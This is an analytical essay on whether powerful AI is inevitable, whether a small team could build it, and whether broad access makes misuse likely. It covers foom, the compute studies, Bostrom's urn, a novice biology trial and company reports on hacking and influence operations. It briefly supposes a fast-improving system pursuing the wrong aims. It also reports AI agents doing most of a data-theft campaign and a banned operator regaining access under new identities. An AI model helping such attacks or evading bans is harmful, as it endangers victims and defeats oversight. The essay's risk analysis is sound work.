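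Barnett and colleagues add three examples of failed restrictions. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press in the 15th and 16th centuries, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. These governments were all trying to stop an existing invention from spreading, so their failures are good evidence that an open-weight model would be hard to recall, but weaker evidence that nobody could prevent the first powerful system from being built. Some restrictions on copying have also lasted. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, even though the secret would have been very valuable to foreigners.

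Human cloning is the counterexample that Barnett and colleagues take most seriously. They reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country any real advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation. The slow payoff is a good reason to doubt that people will refuse AI in the same way, since AI companies can sell what they build straight away. But they also concede that people have refused a feasible technology for about a generation. That is much longer than the delay most people who want to slow down AI are asking for.

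Drago complains that a theory like this can't be proved wrong. If somebody builds a technology, it must have offered a decisive advantage, and if nobody does, it must not have. The complaint is fair if people judge the advantage only after the fact. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by saying in advance which technologies offer a large, quick advantage with no substitute, and AI would presumably be on the list. But then they would have very few past cases to learn from. Nuclear weapons may be the only close one they discuss, and one case is weak support for a law of history.

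### People who changed what happened

Determinists have trouble explaining cases where one person's decision may have prevented a nuclear war. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping depth charges around his submarine.

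The cases of Petrov and Arkhipov show that a single person can matter enormously, but both men were in a position to block something. An AI researcher who refuses to work on a model can't block it, because the company can give the work to someone else. Both men's decisions also concerned the use of nuclear weapons, long after others had built them. Their cases are therefore strong evidence that the invention of nuclear weapons did not fix the consequences, but only weak evidence against the claim that somebody would have invented them.

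Drago's best examples concern development itself. The American government paid for the Apollo programme when no ordinary business had a reason to go to the moon, and he thinks some of the resulting technology might otherwise have taken decades longer. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on price. He argues that the AI industry is another example. Google published the design of the transformer, which today's language models depend on, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors paid for OpenAI without expecting a return, and most people there did not believe ChatGPT would succeed.

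If Drago is right about these decisions, they changed when AI arrived and which companies led. But each decision sped something up, which takes fewer willing people than slowing it down. Renewable energy is the most hopeful example for people who dislike where AI is heading, because its supporters could build a competitor to fossil fuels without first banning them.

Barnett and colleagues also treat humanity's failure to cooperate as if it were a physical limit, but countries could learn to make and check agreements that they can't manage today, perhaps with help from AI. This is a good objection to the word "inevitable", though it offers little reassurance, because countries would have to learn to cooperate before powerful AI is built.

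### Some day, about now, or in this form

"Powerful AI is inevitable" can mean that it will come eventually, that it will come about when people now expect, or that it will come in the form they now expect. People who argue for one of these claims often talk as if they had shown all three.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that powerful AI will be built eventually. Useful inventions tend to be made again when the first attempt leads nowhere. Oleg Losev, a Soviet scientist, made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies reinvented it in 1962. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks path dependence, the extent to which where a society ends up depends on where it started, is probably strong. He thinks people can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that the major ones tend to appear eventually. This assumes a society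 that keeps improving its technology, which he says is hardly a given.

There is much less evidence that powerful AI must come at about the time people now expect. Losev's diode had no successor for 35 years, and the hourglass seems to have been invented more than a thousand years after it could have been. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can change the date, since they say barriers delay technological progress and want to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this is inconsistent, and compares them to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. I don't think it is inconsistent to want an inevitable outcome sooner.

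 Still, if a few engineers can bring the date forward, other people may be able to push it back.

The form a technology takes is the least settled part. Kelly believes that the electric light bulb was inevitable, but not any particular version of it. He describes how six teams, working in wartime secrecy in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, each found the formula for working out whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Each team wrote it differently. Four mostly ignored it as theory, while two used it in experiments, and one of those two teams went on to build the atomic bomb. Almost any of the six could have supplied the formula, but it mattered a great deal which country acted on it.

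A technology can also exist without changing much. On his blog, The Technium, Kelly distinguishes an invention that somebody makes once from one that people widely adopt. Jetpacks were bound to be invented, but not to be widely adopted. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had far less effect in a script with thousands of characters than in one with a few dozen letters.

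Barnett and colleagues predict that AI will replace workers and not just assist them. They point out that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, so they expect companies that remove the human bottleneck to win. Drago replies that tools for individuals could improve faster because they have more customers, and that AI built for narrow purposes could bring many of the same benefits, though he admits he can't guarantee this. He also relied on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, but by late 2026 agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Barnett and colleagues have the stronger case so far, at least for work on a computer.

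The danger may depend much more on when powerful AI arrives and what form it takes than on whether it ever arrives. A ten-year delay would give researchers more time to learn how to control these systems. The form includes who holds the weights, what safeguards the system has and who gets the money. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that wages crash below subsistence level within 20 years at roughly one in three. Mechanize's founders expect people to live well anyway, on investments, welfare and charity. Whether they do will depend on laws and on who holds power, which we can't predict from the order in which technologies are invented.

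### A belief that can make itself true

People who have read the same history still disagree about this, partly because they start with different ideas about how history works. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, sort them into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall.

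Their best illustration is a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees exponential growth throughout the history of technology. Modis sees similar data as the steep middle of an S-curve, which will flatten. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the flattening will take. Neither curve is a reliable guide. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

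Fisher and Severini think science can't settle their three questions. That seems too strong, because anyone can test what AI systems do, and the systems have improved a great deal since the paper appeared in January 2025. But tests can't show whether another company would have built equally good systems a year later. To judge that, people still rely on their general view of history. Those who see history as a steady trend will think one company's choices barely matter, while those who see a string of accidents will think they matter a lot.

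The belief in inevitability also affects what people do. Fisher and Severini trace this to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first because they stood to gain so much. If powerful AI becomes inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Kelly similarly observed that every inventor he had known was rushing to finish before somebody else did.

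The race to build powerful AI resembles a bank run. Each depositor is right to expect the others to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because they all act on that expectation. One depositor can't save the bank by leaving their money in, and one AI company probably can't end the race by dropping out. The replaceability argument is sound when applied to what one company can prevent alone, but misleading about what several could prevent by agreement.

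The claim of inevitability also has a more immediate use in recruiting, since an engineer who believes it has one less reason to turn down a job offer. Drago thinks that talented researchers are scarce, and that Mechanize wants them to believe in inevitability so that they will come and help.

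## The view that a tiny team could build powerful AI

Harris and the founders of Mechanize disagree about whether anyone can stop powerful AI, but they all expect large companies to build it. Many of the people who first worried about AI instead expected a handful of programmers, perhaps in a basement, to write a program that was good at improving programs. It would improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself again, and go from unimpressive to far more capable than any human within weeks, days or even hours.

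People in the field nicknamed this jump "foom". It is the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. A slower version might need all the computers of a large company, whereas in a foom one small project reaches powerful AI with the hardware it already has.

### One insight or many

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Hanson was an economist at George Mason University. They agreed that machines would eventually outthink people and that the world might then change very fast, but disagreed about whether this change would all happen in one place.

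Yudkowsky argued from evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in design, yet humans have been to the moon. He inferred that a modest change in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it can do, and that a programmer might find such a change by chance. An AI system that understood its own code could also help to find the next improvement, which brains could not do as they evolved.

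He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to k more, then one initial improvement leads to kⁿ improvements in the nth round. With k at 0.9, the process has practically died out after 50 rounds, while with k at 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings about 117 improvements. Two projects with k just below and just above 1 might therefore look almost the same from outside until the second began to improve very rapidly.

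Hanson looked at economic history instead. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 1,000 years when they were farmers, and every 15 years since industry began. He thought machine intelligence might cut this to a month or less. But no small group took over the world when farming or industry began, because ideas leaked, neighbours copied them and people traded. Hanson also thought that a capable mind needs a lot of knowledge and many separate skills. He saw no reason why a few programmers working alone should make progress faster than a world economy in which people sell each other their improvements.

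Yudkowsky answered that all this growth came from human brains that hardly changed, so it is weak evidence about what happens when brains improve. That seems right to me, but it leaves him with very little historical evidence for his own view.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about skills, since one training method, predicting text, taught language models to translate, program and do mathematics. Hanson was closer to the truth about who would build these models and how.

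A public contest illustrates Hanson's point. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same eight chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Training became 33 times faster overall, but the average step made it only about 4% faster. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, and contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Still, a few people with eight chips did invent something valuable, a training method called Muon, which large companies have since used in some of the largest Chinese models.

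### A different kind of AI

The contest is about improving a known method, though, and people who still believe a small team could build powerful AI expect a new one. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain might inspire future AI, made their case in 2025. He thinks large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at nearly everything. He expects somebody to discover a learning algorithm more like the brain's and superintelligence to follow quickly.

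Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of around 100 million similar units, and nobody knows how they work. The instructions for building it must fit into some 25,000 genes, which also describe the rest of the body. Yet this design, which has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that companies are making up for this with vast amounts of compute and engineering.

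Byrnes guesses that someone who knew the algorithm could train a system as capable and fast as a person on roughly one gaming graphics card. That would take about a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so Byrnes's system would take about 2 × 10²². A commenter on his essay put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly what a brain performs in a lifetime, at $200,000. At that rate, Byrnes's system would cost about $13,000 to train. The figure depends on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay.

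Byrnes expects a sudden jump in ability because of how the system would learn. A language model imitates human writing, so it becomes useful early but then, he thinks, struggles to get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it well past that level took very little more.

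A brain-like system might therefore look like an academic curiosity until shortly before it overtook everyone. Byrnes estimates that going from "clearly relevant" to superintelligent would take at most 30 person-years of research and zero to two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, put the same work at millions of person-years. Byrnes's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't depend on the system improving itself, because he thinks it would already be overwhelmingly capable by the time it was good at AI research. He expects this to happen in perhaps five to 25 years.

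### Why nobody has found it yet

An obvious objection is that if there were a cheap way to build powerful AI, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years and then arrive all at once, but he thinks it does happen. His examples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

The suitcase is a poor comparison because nobody was spending billions of dollars to improve luggage, as companies are to improve AI. The chain reaction is a better comparison, but it supports only half of his case. Although it arrived suddenly, the six wartime teams Kelly describes show that a sudden discovery need not stay with one small group for long.

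Byrnes also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. It shows that clever people can miss an important idea for more than 160 years. But a proof found with AI settled it in November 2026, which suggests that AI may help find missing ideas. In a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agrees with Byrnes that AI researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He thinks OpenAI's models could start finding them in large numbers as soon as 2027.

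If Pachocki is right and the brain-like algorithm exists, the companies with the best language models will probably find it first. Byrnes expected language models to remain useful tools for researchers, much like a search engine. That looks much less likely now that OpenAI says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

Commenters on Byrnes's essay raised other objections, and the most persuasive to me is that a weak version of the new algorithm would probably come before the complete one. Somebody would combine the weak version with a language model, make money from it and attract competitors, and the large projects would have time to join in. Byrnes replies that this objection only works if some ingredient stays hard to add even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think what it would be. But it isn't surprising that nobody can name the system's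 bottlenecks before it has been built.

Another commenter thought it odd to use something as messy as the brain as evidence that intelligence has a simple core. Byrnes can answer that a short recipe may produce a complicated result. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years to adjust the recipe, so it could be short and still very hard to guess.

A third commenter calculated that storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, at one byte each, would take 100 terabytes. A top gaming card holds about 32 gigabytes, so that would require more than 3,000 cards. The calculation assumes that a model needs one number for every connection, which may be far too many. But it does show how much Byrnes's estimate depends on the brain being wasteful.

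### What 809 language models show

Someone also pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does, but not much better. That would make sense if compute mattered more than clever design. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how much each matters.

The three MIT researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they took its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and estimated its training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from. Then they fitted this equation:

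ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score and c is its compute. The term δ depends on when the model came out, so it captures techniques everybody had learned by then. The term ν captures what is special about the company, the "secret sauce" of the title, and ε is whatever remains. The fit implies that ten times as much compute would raise a score from 50% to about 69%.

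Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They broke down the scores of two models: the best from the first part of their study period, made by Meta, and the best from the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of the first score and 88% of the second. Two models are a small sample, but the difference in scale is large. Compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the techniques that all developers shared were worth up to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

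Technique matters much more below the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in score and the company explains 14%, while 47% is specific to the individual model. The compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, but DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Company technique here includes distillation, so some of these efficient small models probably depend on a large model that someone else paid to train.

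A tiny team can therefore hope to match what the leaders could do a few years ago, but using the same methods it has little chance of overtaking them. (It can also download a leader's model, which is a different danger.)

These findings are little evidence about a method that nobody has tried, because all 809 models are language models and the fitted curve describes how those models improve with compute. A similar study of the language models of 2016 would not have predicted the transformer, which improves along a different curve. Eight people at Google designed the transformer and trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips, but companies needed thousands of chips to turn it into ChatGPT. Byrnes's argument requires the next such invention to become powerful without that many chips, and the study can't show whether it will.

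Technique may also matter more at the frontier now than it did in early 2025. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These models can do vastly more than GPT-4, yet 10²⁶ operations is less than five times what GPT-4 took in 2022. But that many operations would still cost about $67 million at the commenter's price, excluding staff and failed experiments, which is far beyond the budget of a basement project.

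Better methods lower the cost of building powerful AI every year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. A training run that costs 1,000 times what a small team can afford would come within its budget in a little over six years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or in three years if it falls tenfold. But the leading projects can use the same methods, and would have built more powerful AI by then.

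Small teams may not get the full benefit either. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public designs and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a scale that almost anyone could afford, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains amount to less than a doubling per year. The test covered only pre-training and fairly easy questions, but progress in the field doesn't seem to come mostly from one brilliant idea.

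### The jump in pre-training in 2026

Pachocki's post in November 2026 might have changed this. It gave the pre-training loss of 13 OpenAI models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

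The graph plots loss against date, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from better algorithms and how much from companies buying more chips. If better algorithms caused the whole drop, small teams might soon need much less hardware. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute, and a smaller part to automation.

gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the chips it had meanwhile acquired. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. It fits with an observation about the same data by the blogger thezvi, who notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pre-training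 hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, though thezvi doubts this.

The loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to IT之家, Kaplan found almost no difference in loss between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3, though o3 scored 149 on a general index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127.

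So the METR analysis is weak evidence that powerful AI now needs less hardware. Better algorithms very likely contributed to the drop, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much without knowing the compute behind each model. Even a real improvement might be of little use to a tiny team with little hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help a great deal in very large training runs but barely help, or even hurt, in small ones.

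### If any basement will do

The idea that a small team could build powerful AI had a lasting effect on how people thought about AI risk. If a few programmers nobody had heard of could go from nothing to superintelligence in weeks, it would not help to inspect large data centres, persuade famous executives or watch the biggest companies. On this view, the best hope was to work out in advance how to make such a system safe, so that whoever built it first could use the answer. Yudkowsky's institute spent much of the 2010s on theoretical work of this kind.

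The picture also drew more attention to misalignment than to misuse. The programmers in the basement might mean well, but they would have no time to notice that their system had the wrong aims, let alone correct them.

Byrnes reaches much the same conclusion today. He thinks that tens of thousands of people or groups could train a superintelligent system once the algorithm was known, so knowing what every large data centre was running would help governments only slightly. To prevent the discovery itself, governments would have to stop researchers from playing with toy models and publishing papers, which he considers hopeless. He can imagine one group with a big lead keeping its algorithm secret and using the time for safety tests, but he expects that to gain months at best. He would rather people worked in his own field, making brain-like AI safe before it exists.

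On this view, pressuring the large companies could backfire. One commenter expected limits on compute to push them to look for more efficient methods. Another cited the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks OpenAI delayed powerful AI by five to ten years because excitement about language models drew attention away from other ideas. If Chollet is right, the companies that Harris wants to restrain have slowed progress toward the kind of AI that Byrnes fears most.

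The success of language models made regulation look more promising, because they need large numbers of chips, which governments can count. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky himself called for an international ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system, to be lowered over the years as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the ceiling would have to drop to about 1/240 of its original level within five years to keep the same systems out of reach. If it falls tenfold a year, the ceiling would have to drop to 1/100,000, and governments might then have to track computers owned by small firms and universities.

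## The view that anyone with access is the danger

A basement team that could never train a leading model can still subscribe to one or download open weights, and might do terrible harm that way. People who fear this argue roughly as follows:

1. Technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and AI will speed this up.
2. Among the many people with access to AI, a few would use it that way.
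3. Nobody can identify all of those few beforehand, and the threat of punishment won't stop them.

They conclude that the danger grows with the number of people who have access, however decent most of those people are.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy.

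Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which an atomic bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imaginary history, a government could ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the secret and pieces of glass would remain all over the landscape. In the scenario he calls optimistic, Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen to destroy many cities, and the survivors to live under constant surveillance.

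Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the police can't reliably stop small groups from committing even crimes that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and governments can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

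A weapon can meet this standard by being very easy to make or very destructive. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such a group could make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

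Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He guesses that persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce the risk they pose by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation with a new weapon, and halving the residual prevents this only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one.

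Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Robin Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky about foom, is more sceptical. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups doing more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. The lack of such a series is a good reason to doubt that there is a steady trend, but a weaker reason to doubt that a black ball exists, because a black ball would not appear in any data until somebody used it.

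### Why more actors means more accidents

People can cause this kind of harm without malice. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but almost none did. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They became the country's most hated pest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse: when any one of many actors can take a harmful action alone, someone tends to take it because they misjudge its effects.

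Suppose that n actors can each do the harmful thing, and that each has an independent chance p of doing it. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor with access independently has a 1% chance of misusing powerful AI, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five actors, 63% with 100 and over 99.9% with 1,000. Similarly, if a million people have a terrible weapon and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is also 63%.

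In Bostrom and his co-authors' version, everyone means well. Each actor estimates the value of the act with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the act is good. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Whether the act happens depends on the most optimistic actor's estimate, even if the group's average estimate is quite accurate.

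The assumption of independence matters a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain weapon is possible, and that if it is, each actor has a 10% chance of building and using it. Each actor's overall chance is still 1%. But with 1,000 actors the chance of an attack is about 10%, rather than the over 99.9% it would be if their outcomes were independent, because they all fail if the weapon is impossible. A good safeguard on a popular model could have a similar effect, since whatever stops one amateur will probably stop most of the others.

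But if attackers' failures are correlated, their successes are too. Once one group has shown that an attack works, others may copy it. The formula gives only the chance of a first attack, so it can overstate that chance and still leave out most of the damage.

### What well-meaning actors can do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position follow a "principle of conformity" and become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They could do this by sharing and discussing what they know, although this is risky when the information is itself dangerous. Without talking, each could consider how good the act would be if they were the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, an actor who reasons this way should go ahead only if the estimate is above 0.54 with two actors and above 1 with four.

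They could also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a court or a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, though nobody would agree to that rule.

One objection is that the principle would have silenced people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and most of the others who could have leaked them presumably thought that nobody should. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that a fair vote might include outsiders, who might have wanted to know. This reply is a bit too convenient, because anyone who can choose the voters after the fact can get the answer they want. Their stronger reply is that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the rest.

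The curse also works in reverse when an agreement needs everyone's consent, because one pessimist can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. So a treaty to prevent a dangerous release is unlikely for the same reason the release is likely, which is that one party can decide the outcome.

All these remedies work much better on AI companies than on terrorists. A company deciding whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model can ask its competitors what they think, and could agree to follow the majority. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people will do neither, so a government can only limit who gets the means, catch the person in time, or make the attempt less likely to succeed.

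### The trial with 153 novices

Experiments can partly answer whether AI gives small groups the means to cause harm, and there has been one large experiment in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly chose 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

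Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times. People with AI also got further through the work before they failed.

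Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Because so few people finished, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. A determined group could practise using AI for much longer.

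The trial was also easier than a real attack would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

The most serious limit of the trial is that most of its models are now about a year and a half old, and AI has improved greatly since then. Nobody has repeated the trial on this scale with the models of late 2026, so its reassuring result applies to systems that few attackers would now choose. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the trial, suggests that AI agents and specialised biological software may together have abilities that testers miss when they examine each one separately, though it does not measure this effect.

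### Misuse that the companies have caught

The evidence on hacking is much more alarming. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (2026), a political hacker, several people seeking money and a state spy each attacked many victims, in campaigns that would have needed skilled teams a year earlier. Some break-ins took two to three hours, and one person could handle dozens of victims at once.

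In one case reported in Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying* (2026), attackers stole data belonging to around 200 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. People mostly chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that using AI this way also makes attacks harder to investigate, because the sophistication of an attack is no longer good evidence that the attacker is sophisticated.

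Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so we can't infer from them how common such attacks are. The company also has a reason to emphasise danger, since it campaigns for regulation and presents itself as the careful developer. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has little reason to invent stories about criminals using its product.

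Many of the users Anthropic caught worked for governments. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) mentions a group that resembled one the United States has linked to Russian intelligence, and people who wrote software for missiles and armed drones. Governments could already hire skilled teams, so these cases are weak evidence that small groups have gained the power of a state. The lone hackers are better evidence, and they worked without Anthropic's strongest models, which appeared in only one of the company's cases, an attempt at distillation.

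CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the users in the five biological cases Anthropic described were working scientists, which doesn't fit the picture of a madman with a chatbot. The company said it could not claim they intended harm, or show that anyone would have made a weapon. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026), Anthropic thought Claude had helped only a little, partly because the company's filters kept the researcher away from better models. In another case the company banned accounts connected to a military research institute, and the operator later regained access under new identities.

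Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask good follow-up questions, while novices often can't. If so, AI may do more for a trained biologist with a grudge than for the novices in the trial. Such biologists are far rarer, but each is much more likely to succeed.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind a Russian propaganda operation. The operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that this was the first operation OpenAI had stopped that reached the second-highest level on a scale of impact, because politicians had publicly responded to it. But AI-made fakes were a minority of the work, and the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their bosses, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI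 caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The reports to their bosses helped OpenAI catch them. AI saved the operators some effort, but most of their success came from ordinary deception.

### A hacking model with the hacking removed

Anthropic and OpenAI could ban these users, but nobody can ban a person who has downloaded the weights, so the developer of an open-weight model has to limit the danger before release.

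Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version trained with that material scored 90.5%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still very capable at hacking. It also outscored its predecessor, so publishing its weights would still give people more help with hacking than the old model could.

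Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest aim, because the benchmark is the best models anywhere, which other companies guard, rather than the models people could already download. Moonshot could still publish a model with nearly any cyber capability that a closed model already had.

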